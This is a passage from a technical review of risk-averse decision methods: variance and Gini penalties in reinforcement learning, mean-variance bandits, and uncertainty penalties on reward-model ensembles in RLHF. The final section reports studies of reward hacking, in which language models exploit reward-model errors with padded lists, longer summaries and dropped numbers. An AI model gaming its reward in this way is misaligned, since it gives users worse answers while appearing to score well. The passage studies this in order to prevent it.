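in place of the reward r. The difficulty is that J depends on the policy, so every improvement in the policy changes the rewards that the agent is learning from. They therefore use a trust region, which limits how far the policy can move in one update, and derive an update that never lowers the objective. In two financial simulations, this method converged faster than a plain policy gradient for the same objective.

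*Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* removes the difficulty by holding the average fixed. The agent first measures the average reward y of its current policy. It then learns a new policy from the modified reward

r − λr² + 2λyr,

measures the new average, and repeats. While y is fixed, this is an ordinary learning problem, so the designer can use any existing algorithm for it. Measuring y is also easy, because it is a single number, whereas standard policy iteration evaluates every state.

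The weakness is that large rewards can count against the agent. If y is close to zero and λ = 0.2, a reward of 2.5 counts the most, and any reward above 5 becomes negative.

### When success looks like risk

Luo and colleagues tested these methods in their maze, where the safe route avoids a square that gives −15, −1 or 13 points. They trained each agent ten times with different random seeds. With a goal reward of 20, double sampling worked well, but the agent using the method from Tamar and colleagues never learned to reach the goal. When they raised the goal reward to 40, the agent using double sampling also failed to reach the goal, and the method from Liu and colleagues did worse than it had at 20. Mean-variance policy iteration also failed with the larger reward, as described earlier, even though raising the goal reward adds no variance to the safe route.

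Luo and colleagues attribute the large swings in the estimated gradient to its squared totals. At λ = 0.4, for example, a run with a total of 200 contributes 200 to the estimate through the mean and 16,000 through the squared term, so small random differences between runs change the estimate a lot.

Better estimates might not be enough, however, because the objective itself can penalize reaching the goal more often. Suppose an agent either takes the safe route to the goal of 40, for a total of 30, or wanders until the time limit, for a total of −100. If it reaches the goal with probability p, the variance is 130²p(1 − p), which grows as p rises from 0 to ½. At λ = 0.1, increasing p raises the score only if p is already above 46%. An agent that starts below this level and follows the exact gradient learns never to reach the goal, although always reaching it would score far higher. Xia and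 Yu's method can stop at a local optimum in the coin example for the same reason.

A second test simulated a spacecraft landing on the Moon. The agent gets 100 points for coming to rest, and landing on the right-hand half of the ground adds a random reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 90. None of the variance-based methods learned a reasonable policy. The agent trained with Liu and colleagues' method began to land midway through training but soon lost the ability. Mean-variance policy iteration turns the 100 points for landing into −1,900 when λ is 0.2 and y is close to zero, which gave its agent an incentive to stay in the air.

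### Gini deviation

Luo and colleagues propose replacing the variance with the Gini deviation, half the average gap between the totals of two independent runs:

D = ½E|G₁ − G₂|.

The variance is the same expression with the gap squared. To estimate the gradient of D, the agent collects a batch of runs and sorts them by total reward. In effect, this gradient penalises each run by its average distance from the other runs, whereas the variance gradient uses the squared distance from the mean. Large totals therefore influence the gradient of D much less than the variance gradient.

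The change also removes most of the obstacle to success. In the maze example, D is 130p(1 − p), so the score rises with p from p = 0 if λ is at most 1. At λ = 1.2, which Luo and colleagues used in the maze, the score rises with p only when p is above 8%. These thresholds don't depend on the size of the goal reward, which probably explains much of the difference in the results.

The Gini deviation also avoids Borch's objection if λ is at most 1. The mean minus D is the average of the worse of two independent runs, and switching to an option that never pays less can't lower this average. At λ = 1, an option that pays 101 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise scores 1.01, slightly more than a certain payment of 1. At λ = 1.2 it scores 0.81, less than the certain payment, even though it never pays less.

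The paper misstates Glasser's inequality as saying that the variance is at least √3 times the Gini deviation, D. The inequality actually holds for the standard deviation. For example, a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 has a Gini deviation of 0.167, a variance of 0.083 and a standard deviation of 0.289. The algorithm doesn't use the inequality, so the mistake doesn't affect the experiments.

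In the maze, the Gini agent learned the safe route with both goal rewards. In the landing task, it earned about as much as an agent that ignored risk, but it landed more often on the left, where there was no added noise.

Luo and colleagues also tested three simulated robots: a cart balancing a pole, a two-legged runner and a swimmer. In one region of each robot's world, every step added a random reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The Gini agent earned more and spent less time in the noisy region than the agents that penalised total-reward variance. Mean-variance policy iteration also learned to avoid the region in all three tests. Per-step variance suits this task well because each noisy step raises it directly. In two further tests, the noise faded as the robot moved forward, and only the Gini agent clearly tended to move forward.

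These results are good evidence that the Gini deviation is easier to learn with, but weaker evidence about real robots. The noise was in the rewards, not in the robots' movements, and Luo and colleagues chose these three robots because ordinary learning had failed on others with similar noise. In the maze, they tried only three or four values of λ for each variance-based method. The Gini agent also needs a batch of 10 to 50 runs for each round of updates, while two of the methods it was compared with update after every run.

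### Penalising unstable estimates

Many learning agents have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the total reward each action will lead to. Jain and colleagues (2021) added a second critic to estimate the variance of that total. In *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, Panda, Li and colleagues (2026) drop the second critic and instead measure risk by the fluctuations in the first critic's estimates.

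The agent can estimate variance in two ways. "Random scaling" measures how much each value estimate has varied around its running average during training. "Bootstrapping" keeps ten extra copies of the critic, trains each on a random half of the experience, and measures how much their estimates differ. At every step, the agent subtracts the variance estimate, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the value of the next action. The variance estimate is capped so that it doesn't become too large.

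The stated objective is the mean total reward minus β times its variance, but the update optimises something different. A critic's estimate can be stable even when the reward is highly variable. The convergence proof assumes shrinking step sizes, which eventually make the ten copies give the same estimate, so the penalty disappears however much the total reward varies.

Even a perfect estimate of the remaining variance would not give the stated objective, because the agent subtracts it at every step. Suppose a run has ten steps, without discounting, and only the last reward is random, with a variance of 100. The mean-variance objective subtracts 100β, but the update subtracts 100β at each of the ten steps, or 1,000β in all. Subtracting the penalty at every step also makes dynamic programming work here, because the algorithm can treat the penalty as part of each step's reward. The proof requires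 only that the penalty be bounded, not that it be accurate. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policy may differ from the one the true variance would give.

The method reduced the variance of total reward in tests. In a 12-by-12 grid world, the agent could cross a region with random rewards or walk around it, and the average reward was the same inside and outside. With random scaling and β = 0.1, the variance fell from about 3,000 to 500, while the mean stayed between roughly 35 and 40. In a version with continuous positions, the variance fell by 40 to 50%.

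The main practical test was a simulated factory for superconducting wire. Panda and colleagues fitted a model to 58,240 measurements from a real production line. The agent adjusted a heater's current and voltage to achieve a high critical current, which is the most current the wire can carry without resistance. The researchers added the noise to the simulation themselves, with more near the heater's limits and after abrupt adjustments. The table shows the results for random scaling, from 400 runs at each setting.

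| β | Mean critical current (amperes) | Mean total reward | Standard deviation of total reward | Mean of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 339.7 | 58.84 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 332.7 | 57.95 | 5.11 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 318.3 | 56.59 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 322.6 | 57.03 | 2.52 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 329.3 | 58.04 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

Panda and colleagues recommend β = 0.01, which cut the standard deviation of total reward by 63% and lowered the mean critical current by 6.3%. But β = 0.1 gave the same standard deviation with a higher mean. If we score the five values of β by mean minus λ times variance, β = 0 is best for λ below about 0.03, β = 1 from there to 0.09, and β = 0.1 above that, so the recommended value is not the best at any λ. The best β does not rise steadily with λ, which shows that β is not a risk-aversion coefficient in the usual sense. A designer has to try several values and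 measure the results.

The 63% reduction is also measured from an unusually variable baseline. In separate tests of the bootstrapping version, the agent with β = 0 had a standard deviation of 4.48 instead of 6.78, although both versions ignore risk at that setting. Measured from 4.48, the reduction to 2.52 is 44%. Both versions reached 2.52 at β = 0.1, so the factory test only weakly supports the paper's preference for random scaling.

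### Learning from recorded runs

An agent that can't experiment has to learn from a fixed set of recorded runs. This is called offline reinforcement learning. The recordings often come from controllers of mixed quality, so the same action in the same situation may have led to success in one run and failure in another. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (Kang and Kwon, 2026) uses aversion to spread to find reliable actions in such data.

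Their system proposes several actions similar to the recorded ones, estimates a probability distribution of total reward for each, and selects one using a scoring rule. In one experiment, they changed only this rule. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which simulated robots reached their goal, averaged over five training repetitions. The entropic rule penalises the distribution's entropy, another measure of unpredictability.

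| Task | Mean only | CVaR | Entropic | Mean-variance | Kang and Kwon's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a large maze | 77 | 83 | 79 | 80 | 87 |
| Four-legged robot, maze with teleporters | 38 | 54 | 44 | 46 | 71 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze, exploratory data | 84 | 2 | 86 | 85 | 93 |

The mean-variance rule beat the mean alone in all three tasks, but two of the gains were only 3 points and 1 point, which could be chance with five repetitions. Kang and Kwon tuned the penalty coefficient separately for each task, so a poor choice probably doesn't explain the modest gains. Their own rule used the same setting for nearly every task. It also reduced the variance of the learned distributions more than the mean-variance rule did, by 38% compared with 10% in the maze with teleporters.

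CVaR did better than the mean-variance rule in two tasks but almost never succeeded in the third. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes a weakness that may explain this failure. A policy gradient for CVaR uses only the worst runs, so the agent learns nothing from its successes. If those runs all have the same total reward, the gradient is zero. Similarly, in a maze where many recorded attempts fail, the worst cases may look the same for good and bad actions. Luo and Delage add a term based on quantiles (the levels that total reward falls below with given probabilities), which lets the agent learn from every run. In their tests, this worked substantially better than the plain CVaR gradient.

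The rule from Kang and Kwon gives an outcome less weight when a better one is less likely. At the setting they used, its score is approximately the average of the worst of three independent outcomes. The Gini score at λ = 1 is the average of the worse of two, so the two alternatives that did better than variance in these experiments are closely related. Both give extra weight to bad outcomes without treating a large success as a risk.

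## How should a decision-maker explore when it dislikes variance?

Many of the agents in the last section could practise in a simulator before their results mattered, but sometimes that isn't possible. A doctor comparing two new treatments learns about them only by treating patients, and every patient's outcome matters. Learning this way is harder for a decision-maker who dislikes variance, because trying different options makes the outcomes vary more.

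### The multi-armed bandit

The standard model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. In each of n rounds, a player chooses one of K options, called arms, and receives a random reward from it. The player doesn't know the arms' reward distributions, which never change. Pulling an arm has no effect on later rewards, so the problem is an MDP with a single state. The player has to divide the rounds between exploring (pulling arms to learn about them) and exploiting (pulling the arm that looks best so far).

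Regret measures how much the player loses by not knowing the distributions. If the best arm has a mean of 0.6 and the player pulls an arm with a mean of 0.5 a hundred times, the regret is 10. For a fixed set of arms, the lowest regret that a generally reliable algorithm can achieve grows like log n, where n is the number of rounds. If the arms are instead chosen to be as hard as possible for the algorithm and the value of n, the lowest achievable regret grows like √n.

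### The mean-variance bandit

Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, introduced a version for players who dislike variance. Their motivating example is a treatment that works best on average but has bad side effects in some patients. They give each arm the score

variance − ρ × mean,

where a lower score is better. Dividing by −ρ turns this into mean − variance/ρ, so their ρ is 1/λ. At ρ = 0, only variance matters.

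They judge an algorithm by applying the same formula to the n rewards it collects in a single run. The variance is the average squared distance of those rewards from that run's average, whereas per-step variance uses one average for all runs.

### Why exploration adds variance

Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0 and another always gives 1. Neither has any variance, but a player who alternates between them gets rewards of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which have a variance of 0.25.

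By the law of total variance, the variance within a run is the average variance of the arms, weighted by how often the player pulls each, plus the variance between the arms' average rewards. For two arms whose averages differ by Γ, the second part is

q(1 − q)Γ²,

where q is the fraction of rounds spent on one of them. With Γ = 1, it is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 if the player spends a tenth of the rounds on one arm.

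Sani and colleagues call this second part "exploration risk". Because of it, pulling the wrong arm adds to the player's regret in two ways. If that arm's mean-variance score is Δ below the best arm's and the player pulls it only a few times, each pull adds about Δ + λΓ² to the regret.

### MV-LCB and ExpExp

The first of their two algorithms, MV-LCB, adapts UCB1, a standard algorithm for ordinary bandits. In each round, it estimates every arm's variance − ρ × mean from the rewards so far. It then subtracts the margin

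(5 + ρ)√(log(1/δ)/(2s)),

where s is the number of times it has pulled that arm, and pulls the arm with the lowest result. The margin is large when s is small, so the algorithm returns to arms it has rarely tried. The designer sets δ to 1/n², which requires knowing n in advance.

If one arm is strictly best, the regret per round after n rounds is at most on the order of log²n/n, but the constants are large. With ρ = 1 and a gap of 0.1 between two arms, the proof's upper bound on the number of wrong pulls is about 7,200 log(1/δ), which exceeds the total number of rounds until n reaches about 174,000.

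MV-LCB has a more serious problem when two arms have the same score but different means. The arms that always return 0 and 1 both have zero variance, so when ρ = 0 their scores are equal and MV-LCB keeps pulling them equally often. The variance of the rewards it collects stays at 0.25 however long the run lasts.

The second algorithm, ExpExp, avoids this by pulling all the arms equally often for a fixed number of rounds, estimating their scores, and then pulling only the arm with the best estimate. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the setting recommended in the paper's appendix is about 184 pulls per arm. The expected regret per round is then at most 3K/n^(1/3) for any set of arms. (The main text has 2 in place of 3, but the proof doesn't support it.) In this example the bound is 0.28, which is too loose to be useful at ρ = 0, because rewards between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

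Simulations with normally distributed rewards agreed with the theory. For two arms and ρ = 0, Sani and colleagues searched a grid of means and variances for the worst case at each n. MV-LCB's worst regret levelled off, while ExpExp's kept falling. With 15 arms, MV-LCB did better when many arms were clearly inferior, but when the arms were closer together, ExpExp eventually overtook it at some values of ρ.

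### The best possible rates

Vakili and Zhao (2016), in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, asked whether better algorithms could exist. They still measured variance within a run but added up the regret over all rounds. They also compared the player with the best policy for someone who knows the distributions, and that policy doesn't always pull a single arm.

In one example with two rounds and ρ = 1, the first arm has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the second has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.1. Always pulling the first arm gives a total score of 1, where lower is better. Pulling the first arm and then switching to the second if the reward is at least 0.5 gives a score below 0.7, because the second arm's mean is closer to the reward already received. For long runs with a clear best arm, the advantage of such policies never exceeds a constant.

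For a fixed set of arms, regret must grow at least as fast as log n, and a version of MV-LCB achieves this rate. An earlier analysis bounded only an approximation to the regret, whose error could grow like √n.

In the worst case, regret over n rounds of a mean-variance bandit must grow at least like n^(2/3), compared with √n for an ordinary bandit. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000. A rough argument explains the difference. Distinguishing two arms whose scores differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² pulls. In an ordinary bandit, each wrong pull adds Δ to the regret, so exploring adds about 1/Δ, while never finding the better arm adds nΔ. These amounts both equal √n when Δ is 1/√n. In a mean-variance bandit, a wrong pull also adds a fixed amount if the means differ, so exploring adds about 1/Δ². This amount and nΔ both equal n^(2/3) when Δ is n^(−1/3).

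ExpExp achieves this rate, so only its constants can be improved. Vakili and Zhao left open whether one algorithm could achieve both rates without changing its settings.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling explores by drawing random guesses from what the player believes about each arm. According to *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan, 2022), Zhu and Tan were the first to apply it to risk-averse bandits, in *Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Mean-Variance Bandits* (2020). In each round, their main algorithm draws a plausible mean and variance for every arm, calculates each arm's score from these guesses, and pulls the arm with the best score. The guesses vary widely for arms with few pulls, so the algorithm tries those arms from time to time.

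Zhu and Tan also count the variance caused by switching, and prove that total regret against the best single arm grows like log n. The constant is the best possible only in special cases, such as when λ is close to zero. Their bound becomes infinite if an inferior arm has exactly the same mean or variance as the best one.

In simulations with 15 normally distributed arms and 30,000 rounds, the algorithm had lower regret than MV-LCB at every ρ from 0.001 to 1,000. The test favoured the algorithm because it assumes normal rewards. A separate version for rewards of 0 or 1 also beat its MV-LCB counterpart.

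*The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem Under the Mean-Variance Setting* (Hu, Charpentier and colleagues, 2022) improves MV-LCB. The new confidence margin depends on the current round, so the designer doesn't have to know the total number of rounds, n. The paper's proof also allows the rewards of different arms to depend on one another.

The most recent results cover more objectives. *Order Optimal Regret Bounds for Sharpe Ratio Optimization under Thompson Sampling* (Shah, Khurshid and Ghatak, 2025) obtains regret of order log n for the Sharpe ratio when rewards are normal. *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (Chang, 2026) proves that one algorithm achieves both the log n rate and the best possible constant for many objectives, including mean-variance. The algorithm stores every reward, gives the stored rewards random weights in each round,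 and pulls the arm whose weighted rewards have the best score. The proof requires continuous reward distributions without heavy tails, and the experiments used CVaR and the Sharpe ratio, not mean-variance.

Chang defines regret as the number of wrong pulls times the gap between the two arms' scores, so switching between arms adds no further regret. Chang's result doesn't improve on Zhu and Tan's for a player who dislikes exploration risk.

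### What each regret counts

*Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning* (Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao, 2018) considers a player who wants low variance at each step, measured across possible runs. This differs from the variance within a run and from the variance of the final total. The table compares the three for 100 rounds, using the arm that always returns 0 and the arm that always returns 1. The first two rules come from Sani and colleagues.

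| Rule | Variance within a run | Variance at each step | Variance of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate in a fixed order | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick one arm at random and keep it | 0 | 0.25 | 2,500 |
| Pick an arm at random every round | about 0.25 | 0.25 | 25 |

When variance is measured at each step across runs, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, n, so the average loss per round never disappears. Suppose two arms have almost the same mean-variance score, but their means are 1 apart. Which arm the player settles on depends on luck in the early rounds. If half of all possible runs settle on each arm, every later reward has an extra variance of 0.25 across runs. A player who always pulls the same arm avoids this extra variance, but loses a fixed amount per round whenever that arm is clearly worse. Vakili and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid regret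 proportional to n in the worst case, even if the player sees the rewards of all the arms after every round.

The next table converts the results to total regret over n rounds. The worst-case column is empty where the result covers only a fixed set of arms.

| Source | Variance counted | Fixed set of arms | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sani and colleagues | Within a run | log²n (approximate regret) | n^(2/3) |
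| Vakili and Zhao | Within a run | log n | n^(2/3) |
| Zhu and Tan | Within a run | log n | |
| Hu and colleagues | Within a run | log n | |
| Vakili and colleagues | At each step, across runs | log n | n |
| Chang | Each arm's own variance | log n, best constant | |

### Should variance from switching count as risk?

Variation caused by switching between options should count if someone needs the outcomes within a run to be alike. For example, an engineer may try two settings on a coating machine that each produce very even layers, but of different thicknesses. If the engineer switches between them, the components in the batch will differ as much as if one setting had been unreliable.

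The case is weaker for clinical trials, although several of these papers mention them. Suppose treatment A always gives a health score of 0 and treatment B always gives 1. A doctor with λ = 3 has given A to the first 40 of 100 patients when B becomes available. Switching to B gives a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.24, which scores −0.12, while staying with A scores 0. A doctor who maximises this objective would give the remaining 60 patients the worse treatment. Side effects in some patients are a reason to count the variance of each treatment, as Chang does, but not the variance caused by switching to a better one.

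Vakili and colleagues argue that measuring variance at each step suits clinical trials because the doctor has to control the risk to each patient. This is reasonable for a patient who joins before knowing which treatment the algorithm will choose. Once the patient knows, the only variance left is in the outcome of that treatment.

Variation between runs matters more when a single experiment determines what happens to a whole population. Barnhard, Opocher and Singh (2026), in *Stable Policy Learning*, study a researcher who runs one experiment and recommends a policy from the results. From expected welfare, they subtract a multiple of the variance of the population's welfare across the samples the experiment might have drawn. To reduce this variance, they learn a treatment decision from each of many subsamples and treat people with a probability equal to the share of subsamples that favour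 treatment. On average, welfare is the same as with a decision from one subsample of that size. The researcher chooses only once, but a bandit player who settles on an arm by luck runs a similar risk.

Switching can also harm the arms, if they are people. Chen and Lu (2026), in *Bandit Allocational Instability*, give the example of a platform that uses a bandit algorithm to decide whose content to show. They simulated Thompson sampling with two identical arms over 5,000 rounds, and the number of pulls of the first arm varied across almost the whole range from 0 to 5,000. Which arm was pulled made no difference to the expected reward, but a creator who was one of the arms could get nearly all the traffic or almost none.

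*Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that worst-case regret multiplied by the worst-case standard deviation of an arm's pulls must grow at least on the order of n^(3/2), where n is the number of rounds. Suppose a platform uses a bandit algorithm to divide traffic among creators. If the algorithm is at this limit, reducing the standard deviation of a creator's traffic to a tenth increases regret about tenfold. If creators dislike variation enough, the platform should stop learning and divide the traffic equally. The result assumes that the algorithm treats identical arms alike.

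### Tests on data

The mean-variance algorithms above have had little testing outside finance. Sani and colleagues used invented reward distributions, as did Zhu and Tan, and Hu and colleagues took their real data from financial markets. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) used medical data to simulate how a 2001–2002 clinical trial would have gone if bandit algorithms had assigned the treatments. The results favoured the bandit algorithms over simple randomisation, but these were standard algorithms that ignore variance.

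## What happens when the variance measures uncertainty about the reward itself?

A fair slot machine pays 0 or 10 with equal odds on every play. A rigged one pays the same amount every time, either 0 or 10, and the player considers both equally likely. On either machine, the player's next payout has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25. But the fair machine's variance comes from chance (aleatoric uncertainty) and remains no matter how often the player plays, while the rigged machine's variance comes from ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) and vanishes after one play. Epistemic uncertainty also doesn't average out over repeated plays, so before the first play, the total payout from 100 plays has a standard deviation of 50 on the fair machine and 500 on the rigged one.

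The variance penalties in the earlier sections mostly apply to chance. Some researchers working on language models and robots instead penalise ignorance, often measured by how much several learned estimates disagree. Penalising chance expresses a dislike of unsteady outcomes, but penalising ignorance can make sense even for a designer who cares only about the average, because an optimiser tends to pick options whose value the estimates exaggerate, as it does when choosing portfolios.

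### Training against a learned reward

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers of language models often learn one from human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score. The standard version assumes that a person prefers one answer to another with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

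where d is the first answer's score minus the other's. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being preferred. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

This training can exploit the reward model's mistakes. At first both the scores and the answers improve, but later the scores often keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. A common safeguard is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the language model's answer probabilities move away from their starting values. The penalty limits the damage from mistakes but also holds back real improvements.

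A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. That score is usually too high, just as the best of many tested policies looks better than it is.

### Several reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether a group of reward models, called an ensemble, is harder to exploit than one. They usually trained five on the same data, with different random seeds for the final layer and the order of the data. They then scored each answer by the mean of the five scores, by the lowest, or by

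mean − λ × variance among the models.

They credit this formula to three papers on learning agents, including MOPO, and don't cite Markowitz.

Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, because human judges would have been too expensive. They labelled the training data with this model and treated its scores as the true reward when evaluating the results. The ensemble members had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the language model had 1.4 billion. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

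With best-of-12,500 sampling, all three rules did better than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Using the mean still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but using the lowest score or the variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, those two rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which clearly reduced quality.

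Suppose three reward models give answer A scores of 5, 5 and 5, and answer B scores of 9, 9 and 0. B has the higher mean, 6, but its variance is 18, so with λ = 0.1 its penalized score is 6 − 0.1 × 18 = 4.2, and A wins with 5. This is the right choice if B has a flaw that only the third model's score reflects. If none of the scores reflect the flaw and all three models give B an 8, the variance penalty is zero and B wins.

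| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | Exponential rule, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 9, 9, 0 | 6 | 0 | 4.2 | −3 | 1.10 |
| B, flaw missed | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 5, 5, 14 | 8 | 5 | 6.2 | −1 | 5.41 |

Taking the lowest score avoids having to choose λ, but one faulty model's low score can rule out a good answer. The variance penalty uses all the scores, but it counts unusually high ones against an answer. At λ = 0.5, which Coste and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, answer C loses to A even though no model scores A higher than C. This is Borch's objection, with reward models in place of lottery outcomes.

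The exponential rule in the last column comes from Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. It scores an answer by

−β log(average of e^(−score/β)),

which amounts to applying exponential utility to the models' scores. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. If the possible scores are normally distributed, the rule equals the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). It never ranks C below A.

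Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, where a single low score can dominate the exponential rule. But with five models, the variance estimate itself has a typical error of 71%. They also suggest setting β equal to the weight of the KL penalty, so that λ needs no tuning. They admit that they do this for simplicity, and they report no experiments. For the exponential rule, they cite a textbook on stochastic finance, not Markowitz.

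### Later tests of the penalty

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) tested the penalty with 20 reward models in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* and did not find the benefit that Coste and colleagues had found. The table shows how often a trained language model was worse than the one it started from, according to a separate reward model that stood in for the true reward. The columns differ in how far training could move the model from its starting point.

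| Language model | Training | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary | 16% | 20% | 38% |
| | Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | 16% | 20% | 37% |
| | Reward divided by variance | 15% | 19% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 28% | 47% | 64% |
| | Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | 27% | 46% | 62% |
| | Reward divided by variance | 7% | 6% | 5% |

The comparison puts the variance penalty at a slight disadvantage. The right λ depends on the scale of the rewards, and the researchers took 0.1 from Coste and colleagues' work with other reward models. But a larger λ may not help. In a simulation with 50 possible answers, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 increased the chance of a worse policy from 17% to 29%. The errors in the simulation averaged zero, so the penalty steered the policy away from uncertain answers whether they were good or bad.

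Banerjee and colleagues' own method subtracts a weighted average reward for the prompt from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the variance. They derived it by limiting d'Σd, where d lists the changes in the answers' probabilities and Σ is the covariance matrix of the reward errors. The best d is proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the adjusted rewards, much like Markowitz's Σ⁻¹μ, although the paper cites no work on finance.

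The resemblance arises because a language model's answer probabilities work like portfolio weights. Over many prompts, the model earns, on average, the true rewards weighted by these probabilities, so errors in the estimates of different rewards can partly cancel. Randomising therefore spreads the risk from not knowing the true rewards, but it can't spread the risk from chance in a single run.

The same researchers do mention finance in another paper, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), which compares a similar method to the Sharpe ratio and cites William Sharpe but not Markowitz. For each of seven combinations of language model and reward source, they trained 80 models with the method and 80 without. Average true reward hardly differed, but its variance across training runs was 2.5 to 9 times lower with the method.

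In six of the seven combinations, however, the errors were artificial. A language model gave a range of plausible scores for each answer. The researchers drew the training reward at random from that range and defined its midpoint as the true reward. The errors therefore averaged zero, so these tests can't show what happens when all the reward models err in the same direction.

### When all the models are wrong together

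In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how often reward models share errors. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different seeds, then turned each one into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for each size and task were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

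Eisenstein and colleagues found that an ensemble of five separately pretrained reward models chose summaries that beat the original language model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. They also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their mean, without citing Markowitz, but the plain mean usually did as well.

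No ensemble stopped reward hacking entirely. About 8% of the answers in the human preference data for an assistant contained lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly half of the assistant's answers did. Summaries doubled in length and contained longer copied passages. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble members all gave higher rewards to outputs with these changes, so a penalty on disagreement could do little to prevent them.

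The formula for the sixty railway shares explains why. If each of k reward models has an error with variance s², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

s²/k + (1 − 1/k)ρs².

The variance among the models' scores is, on average,

(1 − 1/k)(1 − ρ)s².

The expected squared error of the average and the expected variance of the scores always add up to s², the expected squared error of a single model. If five models have typical errors of 2 points each and those errors are independent, the average is off by about 0.9 points and the scores spread by about 1.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average is off by about 1.9 points but the scores spread by only about 0.6. The variance penalty is therefore smallest when the average is least reliable.

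Adding more models of the same kind doesn't solve this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a larger ensemble removes independent errors, but that training then converges on the policy that scores best under the shared bias. More data may not help either if it covers the wrong answers. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, which is where optimisation pushes the language model. A portfolio optimiser, by contrast, chooses among assets whose returns the analyst has recorded.

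One remedy is to measure how unfamiliar an answer is. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal representations are far from those of answers the language model produced before reinforcement learning. It measures this distance using an inverse covariance matrix. The penalty can catch a strange answer that every reward model scores highly, though it probably also penalises some good but unusual answers.

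Other work tries to improve the uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several methods and found that the reward model's size and starting point mattered most. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for estimates that need less memory and computation than an ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates the reward model's uncertainty and gives unreliable scores less influence on training, which reduced reward hacking in its experiments.

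Disagreement between people needs separate treatment, because more data doesn't remove it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates it separately from the model's own uncertainty and uses both to scale the reward down, instead of subtracting a penalty.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that training a language model conservatively on recorded data can increase reward hacking once the model starts to learn from new answers.

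### Penalties when learning from recorded data

An agent that learns only from recorded data faces a similar problem. It can learn a model of how the world responds to its actions and practise inside that model, but then it may exploit the model's errors. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward r at each step with

r − λu,

where u measures how wrong the model might be about that action in that state. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, the expected penalised total is never higher than the expected total in the real world. An agent that maximises the penalised total is therefore raising a guaranteed minimum. Yu and colleagues describe this as balancing return and risk, without mentioning Markowitz.

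In practice, nobody knows such a u, so Yu and colleagues train several models that each predict a normal distribution for the next state and reward, and set u to the largest predicted standard deviation. This estimate combines randomness in the environment with uncertainty from limited knowledge. The penalty therefore remains wherever the environment is random, however much data the agent has. It is also too small when all the models make wrong predictions with small standard deviations.

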